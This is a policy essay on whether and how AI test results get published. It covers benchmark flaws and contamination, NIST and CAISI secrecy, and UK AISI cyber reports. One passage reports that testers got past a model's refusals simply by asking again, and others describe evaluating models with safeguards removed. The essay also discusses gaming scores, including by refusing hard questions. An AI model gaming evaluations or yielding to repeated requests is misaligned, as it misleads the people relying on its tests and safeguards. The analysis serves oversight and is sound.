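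In June 2020, IBM left the face recognition market, Amazon paused police use of its product for at least a year, and Microsoft said it would not sell to the police until there was a federal law. Nationwide protests about racial justice were probably the immediate cause, but campaigners already had error rates for named products to support their demands.

The EBU has used its study in a similar way. Advanced Television reports that the EBU wants EU and national regulators to apply existing laws on digital services, media pluralism and information integrity.

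There is less evidence that published results help in court. A published result could help someone suing a company show that it knew about a fault and kept selling the product. But Raji and Buolamwini describe Gender Shades being used in letters, campaigns and proposed laws, and they mention no court ruling that relied on it. An institute could also give its results to a regulator privately, so publication matters more when the people who need the evidence are outside government, or when the accused company must be able to challenge it.

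### Finding errors in the test itself

If a test is flawed, publishing its results misleads buyers and is unfair to companies. A recent example is SWE-bench Verified, a test of programming ability that AI companies widely used to compare their models. In each task, the model reads a real problem report from an open-source project and writes a fix, which must pass automated checks that the model can't see. OpenAI created the test in 2024 from an earlier one. Software engineers reviewed 1,699 of the earlier test's tasks, with three engineers on each, and OpenAI kept 500.

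Many bad tasks got through anyway. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 tasks that one of its models failed to solve consistently. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and the audit found serious flaws in 59.4% of the tasks. Many of the automated checks rejected correct fixes, in one case because they required a function name that the task never mentioned. OpenAI picked tasks that gave its model trouble, so the rate for the whole test may well be lower, but the flawed tasks it found still make up about 16% of the test's 500 tasks.

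Models had also been trained on some of the answers. OpenAI had GPT-5 question three models, one each from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and all three could recall details of some tasks or their original fixes. Google's model did this for one task when given only the task's ID. OpenAI concluded that rising scores increasingly reflected how much of the test a model had been trained on. It stopped reporting those scores and recommended SWE-Bench Pro instead.

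The replacement didn't last long either. The best score on its 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI then audited the tasks, estimated that about 30% were broken, and withdrew its recommendation of the test (*Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*).

OpenAI is not neutral, since it created SWE-bench Verified and its models compete on it. But the tasks were public, so anyone who doubted the audit could look at them.

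Outsiders can also catch a company's misleading claims about its own results. After Gender Shades, IBM reported an error rate of 3.46% for darker-skinned women on its own version of the test, but Raji and Buolamwini measured 16.97%. They found that IBM had counted only the results in which its software was more than 99% confident.

Organisations rarely check each other's published AI test results. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) examined about 100,000 of these results and found that for 98.2% of model-test pairs, only one party had reported a result. When several organisations had reported the same measure, their scores differed by more than the paper's 5% threshold about half the time. Most results also lacked at least one basic detail needed to repeat the test, and developers' own reports were the worst in this respect.

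### Training towards the test

Openness also makes it easier for companies to raise their scores without improving their products. The tasks in SWE-bench Verified came from public code that many developers use for training, so the models may have learned the answers by accident. A company could also inflate its score on purpose by training its model on practice questions that closely resemble a published test.

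Full Fact has published its 22 questions and its own model answers, so readers can judge the marking. But it plans more reports over the following year, and developers could now correct those 22 answers without changing anything else.

A company can game a leaderboard, a public ranking of models by score, without seeing any of the questions. Suppose it has 20 equally good versions of a chatbot, each with a 60% chance of answering any question correctly. On a 500-question test, the luckiest version will typically score about 64%. If the company can enter all 20 and publish only the best score, it gains about four points through luck alone, which could easily put it ahead of a better rival.

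Another way to improve a score is to avoid hard cases. Ho and colleagues cite a study of public report cards for heart surgery, which concluded that the cards did more harm than good because they changed which patients hospitals treated. An AI assistant could similarly refuse difficult questions. The EBU left refusals out of its error rates, so an assistant could have lowered its rate this way. There is no sign that any did, since the assistants refused only 0.5% of the questions, compared with 3% in the BBC's first test.

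### What happened to the evidence for restaurant hygiene grades

Even a real improvement in scores may not help the people a test is supposed to protect. Restaurant hygiene grading in Los Angeles County, which began in January 1998, was for years the standard example of successful disclosure. In a 2003 study, Jin and Leslie found that inspection scores rose, customers responded to the grades, and hospital admissions for foodborne illness fell by 20% compared with the rest of California.

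Nearly 30 jurisdictions, from New York City to South Korea, adopted grading after the study came out. Ho and colleagues found that officials and commentators had cited its finding that illness fell in 61% of the policy debates they identified.

Ho and colleagues reproduced the 20% figure from the original data, which covered 1995 to 1999. They then collected hospital records from 1983 to 2009, which showed that a large salmonella outbreak in Southern California had peaked in 1994. Illness was therefore already falling when Los Angeles introduced the grades. They also found almost the same "effect" when they applied the original method to other Southern California counties, which had not changed their grading.

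Jin and Leslie (2019) defended their result in a reply published under the same title. They pointed out that illness had fallen in Los Angeles compared with central and northern California, but conceded that the difference from the rest of Southern California was not statistically significant. They suggested the grades might have had effects beyond Los Angeles. *Did Restaurant Hygiene Grading in Los Angeles Immediately Reduce Foodborne Illness*, a response to them, reported that adding only two earlier years of data removed the effect. It also argued that effects on neighbouring counties would undermine the original comparison. I think the critics have the stronger case.

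 The outbreak explains the fall in illness across the whole region, including the counties without new grades.

Ho and colleagues' reanalysis removed the evidence that fewer people fell ill, but it did not re-examine the findings on inspection scores and customers, so the grades may still have changed how people behaved. The face analysis and news studies also counted errors without measuring whether harm fell. The reanalysis is a reason for caution about *Actionable Auditing* too, because adding two more years of earlier data undid the hygiene result, and Raji and Buolamwini had no earlier data for Amazon and Kairos.

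### How NIST combines public names with secret data

NIST's face recognition tests avoid several of these problems. Developers send in finished software, and NIST runs it on private images, so nobody can train on the answers. Developers can usually submit to the main tests only once every four months, according to NIST's *Face Technology Evaluations* (2016). That makes it hard to enter 20 versions and hope that one scores well by chance.

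The 2021 version of NIST's *Application and Agreement to Participate in the Face Recognition Vendor Test* bans anonymous participation and states that NIST will publish all results with the organisation's name. A developer can withdraw without a public record only before NIST receives its software, and therefore before it knows its score.

Requiring businesses to publish their results makes a difference because many businesses don't publish them when they have the choice. Maricopa County, Arizona, let restaurants decide whether to post their hygiene grades online, and *Incomplete Disclosure*, by Bederson, Jin and colleagues, found that only 58% of inspections led to a posted grade.

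NIST has not always required participants in its tests to be named. In 2024 it announced Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA), a programme that was closer to consumer-facing testing because it studied how AI affects people in realistic use. NIST (2024) said participants could choose to be anonymous, although the public would still see the results for every system. Researchers could learn from anonymous results how well the technology worked, but buyers couldn't use them to choose a product.

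NIST has returned to publishing names with its AI Technology Evaluation (AITE), launched in July 2026. In a road map, NIST (2026) promises a leaderboard that gives each model's name, its scores and the uncertainty in them, while the test data stay secret. NIST also says in its *FAQs* that it will protect the data and models it receives as controlled unclassified information. This combination of named scores and restricted data is close to what an institute doing both kinds of testing would need.

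At its launch, though, AITE had published almost nothing that identified a model by name. In July 2026, NIST's *AITE Overview* listed only one model, called "Example Model 1". The three tests it listed covered controlling tiny semiconductor devices called quantum dots, checking variations in human genomes and recognising public safety incidents in images. None of these would help a parent decide whether a chatbot is safe for a child. NIST eventually wants hundreds of tests, and it warns that results on the current few may not carry over to other tasks.

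Both programmes depend on developers volunteering. A company that expects a bad result can choose not to take part, and the face recognition rules allow it to submit software that it doesn't sell. The consumer association that buys its chatbots at the normal price has neither problem. CAISI, which is also part of NIST, has published evaluations of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek, according to NIST's news listings.

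Secret data also make errors harder to find. Outsiders can't search NIST's test data for the kinds of flaws that OpenAI found in SWE-bench Verified, so they have to rely on NIST to find its own mistakes.

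## How US testing moved from published reports to a classified benchmark

CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, is part of the agency that runs the public face recognition tests, and in its early years it also published scores for named American models. In June 2026 President Trump put the National Security Agency (NSA) in charge of a classified benchmark for AI models' hacking abilities. A week later *The Wall Street Journal* reported that officials had told CAISI to stop issuing public reports.

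### How CAISI tests an American model

The process starts with an agreement between CAISI and the developer. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* announced the agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI on 5 May 2026 and described how the arrangement works.

The developer gives CAISI access to the model, often in a version with weaker safeguards or none, so that refusals don't hide what it can do. But customers can't use that version, so a buyer learns little from the results about the product on sale.

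CAISI's staff run the tests, and specialists from other agencies may take part. The specialists give regular feedback through TRAINS, the interagency taskforce that CAISI leads. The agreements also allow testing in classified environments, where an NSA expert could, for instance, check whether a model can exploit a software flaw the government has kept secret.

The results go to the developer and to officials. NIST says the agreements are meant to share information, encourage "voluntary product improvements", and help the government understand what AI can do and the state of international competition. It doesn't list informing the public as a purpose. The earlier agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI didn't provide for public transparency either, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

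The Commerce Department later removed its page about the May agreements. According to a Reuters report relayed in The Next Web's *The US Commerce Department deletes website details*, the link to the page first produced an error message and then led to CAISI's general website, which lacked the details. Neither the department nor the White House immediately explained the removal. The testing may well have continued, and the removal hid little because MeriTalk's *CAISI enters security testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI* and other press reports had already covered the announcement.

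### The 2024 division between unclassified and classified tests

Under President Biden, one American institute was supposed to test for dangerous capabilities and also do something close to consumer testing. In National Security Memorandum 25, of October 2024, the White House told the AI Safety Institute, CAISI's predecessor, to lead voluntary unclassified tests of new models for cyber, biological and chemical risks and for the ability to act autonomously. Where appropriate, the tests were also to cover privacy, discrimination and bias, freedom of expression, and the safety of individuals.

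Other agencies got the classified work. The NSA was to build rapid tests of whether models could speed up cyberattacks. The National Nuclear Security Administration was to test for nuclear and radiological risks, using the nuclear secrets known as Restricted Data if necessary. The Energy Department, the Department of Homeland Security and the institute were to plan classified tests for chemical and biological threats.

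Agencies had to send the institute their test results within 30 days, as far as secrecy rules allowed, and the institute would tell a developer if anyone in government found a serious danger. This gave the institute more information than its own tests provided, but it also meant the institute could have published a reassuring unclassified result while knowing about a worrying classified one.

The memorandum required the institute to report its findings to the president at least once a year, but not to publish them. Officials could therefore choose whether to issue public reports, and a later administration could stop issuing them without violating the memorandum.

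A presidential order no longer supports this division. On 5 June 2026 Trump signed *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11*, which "rescinds and replaces" the earlier memorandum and its associated guidance. It mostly covers how military and intelligence agencies should buy, use and secure AI. It directs the NSA and the Director of National Intelligence to prepare standard test methods "at appropriate classification levels", but does not mention CAISI or the Commerce Department.

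CAISI still has its part of the old arrangement, because the Commerce Department told it in June 2025 to lead unclassified evaluations. But other agencies are no longer required to send it their results. The instruction to consider bias and individual safety is also gone, and the Commerce Department had already left both out of CAISI's duties.

### What the American institute published before June 2026

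In November and December 2024, the American and British institutes jointly published results from their pre-release tests of two American models, an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1. They published each report within weeks of the model's launch. The reports named the models and gave their scores, so a government tester could evidently publish some findings about companies' products even though it depended on those companies' consent.

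Under the Trump administration, the best-known public reports have been about Chinese models. CAISI first published an evaluation of several DeepSeek models, then reported on Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking in December 2025. A footnote in the Office of Senator Ted Budd's *CAISI Letter* (2026) dates an evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro to 1 May 2026.

The report on Kimi K2 Thinking contained much of the information a buyer would want. CAISI compared the model with others on hacking, programming, science and mathematics, and named the American models. On Cybench, a set of hacking challenges, OpenAI's GPT-5 solved 73.5%, Anthropic's Opus 4 solved 46.9% and Kimi K2 Thinking solved 40%. CAISI concluded that Kimi was the most capable Chinese model at its release but behind the leading American ones.

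CAISI also measured censorship by asking the models questions in four languages and counting how many of the Chinese Communist Party's talking points their answers agreed with. Kimi K2 Thinking's answers agreed with about 26% of them in Chinese and 7% in English. This finding is about how a product treats its ordinary users, though CAISI made it as part of its work on foreign adversaries.

Moonshot had released Kimi K2 Thinking as an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run. CAISI therefore didn't need the company's cooperation to test it, just as the consumer association didn't in the refund example.

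These reports cover only a small part of the testing. In May 2026 NIST said it had completed more than 40 evaluations, while there were only a handful of public reports on named models, American and Chinese combined. These figures can't be used to calculate a publication rate, because NIST was counting evaluations under its agreements with developers, which may exclude the Chinese models, and it didn't explain whether several tests of one model count separately.

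### Executive Order 14409 and the classified benchmark

Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), on 2 June 2026. Section 3 creates a new way to assess AI models. It gives the job to the Treasury Secretary, the Secretary of War (the administration's name for the Defense Secretary) acting through the NSA's director, and the Secretary of Homeland Security acting through the head of CISA, the civilian cybersecurity agency. They must consult several other officials, including the Commerce Secretary, acting through the director of NIST, but the order does not mention CAISI.

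These officials must develop a "classified benchmarking process" to assess models' advanced cyber capabilities. They must also determine the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The order gives "such a determination" to the NSA's director, who must consult the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser, the head of CISA and, as appropriate, others from the War Department. This second list omits NIST and the Commerce Secretary.

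The NSA's director, the head of an intelligence agency, makes this determination, but the wording leaves some doubt about what the determination covers. Grammatically, the phrase refers to the threshold. In an essay for Tech Policy Press, Merve Hickok, president of the Center for AI and Digital Policy, takes it to include the decision on each model (Hickok (2026), in *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order*).

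The order directs officials to share assessments with "AI developers and researchers as appropriate", but doesn't name anyone to decide when sharing is appropriate. Senator Ted Budd later wrote that the NSA's director decides, which may be how it works in practice. The order also doesn't mention sharing assessments with Congress, companies that buy AI or the public.

The order classifies the benchmarking process but does not forbid publication, so an official with the right authority could release an overall score while keeping the tasks secret. The order also covers only cyber capabilities, so it does not require secrecy about CAISI's tests of chemistry, biology or censorship.

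Developers can ask the government whether a model they are building counts as covered. If it does, they can give the government access for up to 30 days before they release it to "other trusted partners". They can also work with the government to choose those partners, who get early access so that they can strengthen the cybersecurity of critical infrastructure. The release to partners may come well before the public launch.

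Participation is officially voluntary, and the order states that it doesn't authorise mandatory licensing. The Congressional Research Service warns that major developers could decline to take part, which would leave gaps in coverage. It also notes that the administration required Anthropic to suspend access to a model with advanced cyber capabilities. The National CIO Review's *Federal AI Standards Director Resigns Three Months After Appointment* reports that some companies changed their launches or temporarily restricted access while dealing with government review requests and export controls. Companies that have seen this may not feel free to refuse a review.

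### The halt in publication

Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* summarises the *Journal*'s 9 June report on CAISI. According to unnamed sources, officials including Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, told CAISI to pause its public reports on AI models while the government put the order into effect. The sources linked the instruction to growing concern that advanced models, including Anthropic's Mythos, could help people carry out cyberattacks or develop biological weapons.

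CAISI was expected to keep testing models and working with other agencies. Some officials thought the order had given a new group work CAISI was already doing, so a dispute over who should do that work may also have played a part. A White House spokeswoman told the *Journal* only that many agencies were contributing to the president's AI agenda.

CAISI was in a weak position to resist. Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, had lost his job as director in April after four days. His replacement, Chris Fall, resigned in July.

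### The Kimi K3 assessment

The joint American and British assessment of Moonshot's Kimi K3 still came out on 23 July, six weeks after the halt began. Moonshot had released the model a week earlier and planned to let anyone download it by 27 July. Network defenders therefore had at most a few days' warning of what attackers would be able to run on their own machines.

One of the tests was ExploitBench, a public benchmark from Carnegie Mellon University. It gives a model 41 recent flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser, and measures how far the model gets towards a working attack. NIST reported scores of 32% for Kimi K3 and 24% for GLM-5.2, previously the best open-weight model for cyber tasks. The top American models averaged 76.2%, according to Shen (2026) in *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*.

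The gap was even larger at the most serious stage of an attack, where the attacker can run any code on the target. The best American models reached this stage on an average of 20 of the 41 flaws, while Kimi K3 didn't reach it on any.

A second test, The Last Ones, simulates an attack on a company network with about 20 computers. It has 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. On average, Kimi K3 reached step 17, GLM-5.2 reached step 11 and the best American models reached step 28.5. Kimi K3 completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts, while the two most reliable models managed it in six and seven.

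The institutes concluded that Kimi K3 could attack small, weakly defended company systems by itself once someone gave it a way in. They also found that its safeguards didn't stop it from attempting attacks. But the simulated network had no active defenders, and setting off alarms carried no penalty, so the test probably overstates how well the model would do against a real company with good security. The institutes called the results preliminary.

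The assessment gives the best American models' results only as averages and doesn't name the models. The Kimi K2 Thinking report shows how much an average can hide. If CAISI had averaged GPT-5's and Opus 4's Cybench scores, readers would have seen about 60%. They wouldn't have known that GPT-5 was nearly 27 points ahead of Opus 4, or that Opus 4 had done slightly worse than gpt-oss, OpenAI's free, downloadable model.

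Security seems unlikely to be the main reason for leaving out the names. The names might help an attacker choose between American models, but the testers had switched off safeguards that the public versions have. The assessment's findings about Kimi K3 were more useful to attackers, because they would soon be able to download that model and it didn't refuse to help.

The assessment doesn't explain the choice, but there are other possible reasons for it. American companies give CAISI versions of their models without safeguards, and may have agreed to do so only if it keeps the results confidential. A named score could also mislead customers if it came from a version they couldn't use. Outsiders can themselves run ExploitBench on the public versions of the American models, but refusals may lower the scores.

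Whatever the reason, the assessment named the foreign company's model and left the American ones anonymous, so readers can't use it to compare American products. This also looks bad for an institute that is supposed to be impartial.

### Whether the halt was a pause or an end

According to the *Journal*, the halt was supposed to last while the government implemented the order. The main deadline for implementation was 1 August, and the White House announced that it had met that deadline. But on 8 November, three months later, the Associated Press reported that CAISI "has stopped publishing its research" and had no permanent leader (ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026)). Officials may still intend to end the pause, and they may consider the order's implementation unfinished.

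In October, Scale AI published the results of DualChem, the chemistry test it had developed with CAISI. But publication by a private partner doesn't show that CAISI was again free to issue its own reports.

The reported shift of CAISI officials towards the White House had also put the center's independence in doubt. PBS News' *Staff at U.S. center for AI safety* (2026), another version of the Associated Press story, says the officials were recently asked to report informally to the White House. As far as public reports show, this had not changed by early December.

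### The unreleased framework and the lawsuit

The order also called for a framework of rules for companies that volunteer their models for review. On 3 August the White House announced that it had finished the framework but would not disclose its contents. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had seen a draft. Constantin (2026) reported in *The White House says its AI framework is done* that the benchmarks and thresholds were classified, while the framework was unclassified but not public.

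Protect Democracy, a group that campaigns against abuses of executive power, requested the framework on 7 August under the Freedom of Information Act, which lets anyone request government records, with some exceptions. On 1 September it sued two White House offices and the Commerce and Treasury departments to enforce the request. In *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*, the group argues that the government is choosing, without oversight from Congress or the public, which companies can release their products (Allen (2026)).

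Gold (2026) reported in *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework* that more than two dozen organisations from the left and the right had written to the White House to ask it to release the framework.

The government's first answer came quickly, but almost all of the 132 pages released by the White House science office were redacted. According to Marcus (2026), in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*, they showed little except that the office's director and the US chief technology officer had taken part in the discussions. In September the two sides agreed on which documents the government would look for: the framework's text, the legal authority for it, the names of the trusted partners, and the terms for joining a new clearinghouse on software flaws called Gold Eagle.

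On 30 October the government refused to release any of the 30 records it had found, 60 pages in all. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) goes through the list the government had to provide. One record is the framework itself, a seven-page document dated 31 July. Another is a seven-page draft executive order from May, which the government identified as the record about its legal authority. The other 28, totalling 46 pages, are messages telling AI companies which trusted partners could have early access to a covered model.

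The government withheld the framework partly on national security grounds, partly under a 2015 law on sharing cybersecurity information, and partly to protect internal deliberations and legal advice. It withheld the draft order only to protect internal deliberations and legal advice. For the messages to companies, it cited national security, the 2015 law and commercial confidentiality, because it had identified the partners from the companies' confidential customer lists.

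The national security exemption covers properly classified information, but the framework was unclassified according to the August report. Outsiders can't tell whether officials later classified some or all of it or whether the earlier description was wrong.

This list of withheld records shows that the messages about trusted partners began on 25 June, five weeks before the date on the framework. Officials were therefore approving partners before they had finished the written rules.

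In October, *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) pointed out that the public also didn't know which models the framework covered, who had access to it, or whether it prevented companies from sharing models with foreign governments. Bot Mutiny found no court ruling on the government's reasons among the documents it reviewed in early November. As far as public reports show, the framework was still secret and the dispute unresolved in early December.

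### How much of the secrecy the security case can justify

The NSA has good reasons to keep parts of its benchmark secret. Hickok, a critic of the order, acknowledges that classification stops adversaries from working out which attacks the government can detect. If the benchmark uses unpatched software flaws, publishing its tasks would reveal them to attackers.

These arguments justify hiding the tasks, the elicitation methods and probably the threshold, but they are less convincing for the framework. Publishing how a company requests a review, how long the review takes and how to challenge the outcome wouldn't help anyone break into a computer. If the framework also contains sensitive details, officials could remove those and publish the rest. The government told Protect Democracy that no part could reasonably be separated, but a judge in a Freedom of Information case can read the disputed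 pages in private and check whether that is true.

Secret testing also creates a security risk. The Congressional Research Service warns that the new process puts sensitive details about models and cyber threats into federal computer systems, which makes those systems a target. Withholding the results from the public does not reduce this risk.

Hickok's main criticism is that companies will learn how their own models scored, but almost no one else will. Even some of a model's developers may not find out, because they lack security clearances. Many of the people who protect American infrastructure from hackers won't find out either. Smaller AI companies and researchers won't be able to tell how the NSA chose its threshold or whether it applies it consistently. Hickok also expects foreign governments to distrust AI systems that an American intelligence agency has approved.

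She contrasts this with drug approvals and vehicle safety, where the government publishes its criteria and courts or independent experts can eventually review the records. The comparison is fair for the rules but works less well for the tests themselves, because tests of dangerous AI capabilities, unlike car crash tests, could show people how to cause harm.

Hickok also objects that the order provides no unclassified summary for Congress, no role for the government's auditors and no way to get information through public records requests. The order omits these measures without forbidding them, and Protect Democracy was able to file a records request. But the group received redacted pages and then a complete refusal, so Hickok's prediction about public records has so far been right in practice.

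Budd, a Republican from North Carolina, accepts more of the security case. In a letter of 30 June to Cairncross and the White House science adviser, he praised the NSA's expertise and supported its role, but also asked the White House to let CAISI publish its research "to the extent possible". The Office of Senator Ted Budd's *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models* (2026) gives his reasons: CAISI's reports help other researchers build better tests, and its findings about security weaknesses in DeepSeek's models helped businesses avoid unsafe products. His proposal would keep a secret tester and a public one side by side, much as the 2024 memorandum did.

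On 13 August, Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party, wrote to Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick to ask why CAISI had lost two directors, removed the details of its agreements and stopped publishing reports (House Select Committee on the CCP Democrats, 2026). He also complained that CAISI's latest evaluations of Chinese models no longer included findings on censorship and propaganda. The administration's own AI Action Plan had told CAISI to research this subject and publish evaluations "as appropriate".

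The Kimi K3 assessment may have been limited for innocent reasons. It was preliminary, and the institutes ran only selected cyber tests because of how Moonshot hosted the model. But Moonshot planned to make the model downloadable by 27 July, after which CAISI could have run it on its own computers. When NIST updated the assessment on 12 August, it still contained only cyber results.

This omission is the hardest to justify on security grounds, because an attacker gains nothing from learning how often a chatbot repeats a government's talking points. Someone who uses the chatbot to read about Chinese politics would want to know. Yet the assessment left this finding out and published detailed results on the model's ability to hack.

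## How the UK institute publishes some results and withholds others

The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), which produced the Kimi K3 assessment with CAISI, kept publishing under its own name in the summer of 2026 while CAISI had to stop. UK AISI is the closest existing example of one institution that both tests for catastrophic misuse and studies how chatbots affect ordinary people. The UK government wanted both from the start. *Introducing the AI Safety Institute*, a government paper, argued that governments should provide "publicly accountable evaluations" of AI and that only governments could run national security tests, because the testers need very sensitive knowledge.

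The institute is most open about its hacking tests and much less open about its chemistry and biology tests.

### Cyber results for named models

In April 2026 the AI Security Institute published its tests of Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model that the company considered too powerful for general release. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* gives results for "capture-the-flag" challenges, in which a model must break into a system to retrieve hidden text. Mythos Preview completed 73% of the expert-level challenges. A year earlier, no model could complete any of them.

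The model was also the first to finish The Last Ones, the simulated attack on a company network that the two institutes later used on Kimi K3. It succeeded in three of ten attempts and completed an average of 22 of the 32 steps, while the runner-up, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. It failed a second simulation, Cooling Tower, which involves industrial equipment. But it got stuck in the ordinary office computers on the way to the equipment, so the failure showed little about whether it could attack the equipment itself. In May the institute tested a newer version of the same model, which finished The Last Ones in six of ten attempts and Cooling Tower in three (Shah, 2026, *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*).

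The April report also discloses part of the elicitation method. Each attempt at a simulation had a budget of 100 million tokens, the chunks of text a model reads and writes. The model was still improving when it reached that limit, so outsiders know its scores aren't the highest it could reach. The institute also gave organisations basic advice such as installing security updates. It didn't publish the prompts or a transcript of a successful attack.

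In mid-2026, a second report, the AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, found that two Chinese open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well as the best closed models released four to seven months earlier. Defenders therefore have roughly that long to prepare before attackers can run models with similar abilities on their own machines.

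This report contains details that an attacker could use. It identifies GLM-5.2 as the strongest open-weight model for hacking at the time. It estimates that a full attempt at a simulation cost $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, compared with about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6. It even explains that the testers got past DeepSeek's occasional refusals by asking again. The institute presumably judged that attackers would work this out within minutes, and that defenders would benefit from knowing how weak the safeguard was.

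Both reports name the Anthropic and OpenAI models that the British institute used for comparison, so the institute probably does not usually withhold such names. The joint Kimi K3 assessment did not name the American models, and the American side may have asked for this.

The cyber reports are only modest evidence that the institute will publish findings companies dislike. A high hacking score is not very embarrassing for a company that has already announced its model is too dangerous to sell widely. Publishing a report that a popular chatbot gives bad medical advice would be stronger evidence.

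Like CAISI, the institute sometimes tests models without their usual safeguards. In one set of tests, it switched off the developers' cyber filters, according to eWeek's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents*.

### Trends without a ranking of products

On 18 December 2025 the institute published the Frontier AI Trends Report, its first public overview of two years of testing. The report combines results from many models to describe how abilities are changing in cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, autonomous behaviour, safeguards and influence on people. According to the AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends report factsheet* (2025), the government wanted to build trust and give the public "visible proof" of its commitment to responsible AI.

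Pooling results suits hazardous-capability testing fairly well. A minister deciding whether to spend more on defences against biological attack needs to know what the best models can do and how fast they are improving, but gains little from knowing who made them. Pooling also lets the institute avoid an argument with a company whose next model it wants to test.

Pooling results is much worse for consumers. A finding that safeguards are improving in general doesn't help someone choose a chatbot for a child, because the one they are considering may be an exception.

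### What the institute reveals about chemistry and biology

The institute's early publications show that it can report on models' weapons-related knowledge while disclosing little. In a statement of its approach, the AI Safety Institute (2024), as it was then called, reported testing language models released between 2021 and 2023 on 101 microbiology questions. Accuracy rose from about 5% to 60% in two years. The institute did not name the models or publish the questions, and it gave no human expert score for comparison.

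In May 2024 the AI Safety Institute reported results on a larger set of more than 600 private questions, written by experts in chemistry and biology, and concluded that several models had expert-level knowledge. It again withheld the models' names. This result was more useful because readers could tell roughly what the scores meant, but they could not check the comparison with experts.

The institute has been vaguest about uplift. Its 2024 statement says that chatbots and web search often gave users about the same information, but that in some "specific use-cases" a chatbot could coach a user through problems in a way a search engine could not. It does not name those uses. This keeps the information from attackers, but it also prevents sceptical readers from checking the claim. The statement adds that the models were often wrong and might make a novice less capable.

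The joint British and American reports on Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1 in late 2024 were exceptions, because they included biology tests. So the institute has no absolute rule against publishing biology results under a company's name. Since 2025, though, its most detailed public reports on named models have been about hacking.

One sensible reason for the difference is the audience. Organisations of every kind have networks to defend, so a public warning about hacking reaches many people who can act on it. Far fewer people can act on a warning that a model is good at a particular step in growing a virus, and most of them work for governments or laboratories that the institute can contact privately.

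### Findings that reach the public through the developer

The institute shares much of its work with AI companies. Its researchers look for ways around a model's safeguards and report them to the developer, which can then fix the safeguards. The AI Security Institute's *How we're working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* describes this as voluntary collaboration with Anthropic and OpenAI, meant to inform governments and make the products more secure.

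Some of these findings later appear in system cards, which describe a model's abilities and the tests its developer ran. According to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, OpenAI's card for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's for its Mythos and Fable models list several vulnerabilities found by UK AISI but none found by CAISI.

This arrangement makes at least some results public, with the developer's name attached. But the developer writes the card, and can describe a serious flaw as minor, or mention three faults it repaired and omit a fourth it didn't. Readers would need the institute's own account to notice, and they usually don't have it.

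### Open tools and closed questions

The institute publishes its software more freely. In 2024 it released Inspect, a program for running tests on AI models, and by that November other governments and some leading developers were using it. In *The AI Safety Institute reflects on its first year*, the institute announced the release of dozens of ready-made tests for Inspect. In June 2026 it began releasing parts of the other software behind its evaluations.

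These tools let a university or a consumer group run its own tests cheaply, and they let outsiders look for faults in the software. Anyone who read Inspect's code could see a bug that marked correct answers as wrong, but outsiders could not see a bad question in the private biology set.

### What stays unpublished, and who decides

By its first anniversary in November 2024, the AI Security Institute had tested 16 models. In a post from the same period, it listed published results for four, along with "several pre-deployment tests". The public had therefore probably seen results for about a quarter of the models, though the joint reports on Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1 came out soon afterwards.

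The institute sometimes discloses unpublished results later. The 2026 report on open-weight models mentions that, in internal tests of models released between January and September 2025, open-weight models trailed the best closed models by six to ten months. Defenders would have liked to know that in 2025, but the institute published the figure only when it had a newer one to compare it with.

In its clearest statement of publication policy, from February 2024, the institute said it would keep the details of its methods confidential so that nobody could manipulate the tests, and would aim to publish "a select portion" of its results. It said it would restrict information that was proprietary, sensitive, or related to national security. In its anniversary post it repeated that it could not release everything because the results "often contain sensitive material".

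The first and last of these grounds are familiar, but "sensitive" could mean almost anything, from a dangerous laboratory technique to a finding that a minister would dislike. The policy does not require the institute to publish unfavourable results, meet a deadline for publication, or say which ground applies when it withholds a result. An institute could therefore comply with the policy whether or not it disclosed results selectively.

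The policy also doesn't name anyone who can veto a release. In practice, the ministers in charge of the institute's department probably can, and a developer probably can too if it objects to revealing its trade secrets.

A company can hold to such an objection even when Parliament asks for the information. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, had published a redacted report on how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. The chair of a House of Commons committee asked Anthropic for the full version. White (2026), who heads the company's British and Irish business, refused in a letter of 4 December, *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, saying that the missing information was commercially sensitive and could help other developers move faster. White accepted that the redactions make it hard for others to verify METR's work. UK AISI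 was not involved, but it depends on Anthropic for access.

The institute says that it never endorses a model as safe and that its tests are not "government safety certificates". A company therefore can't present the absence of a critical report as official approval, although customers may still see it that way.

### Research on how chatbots affect their users

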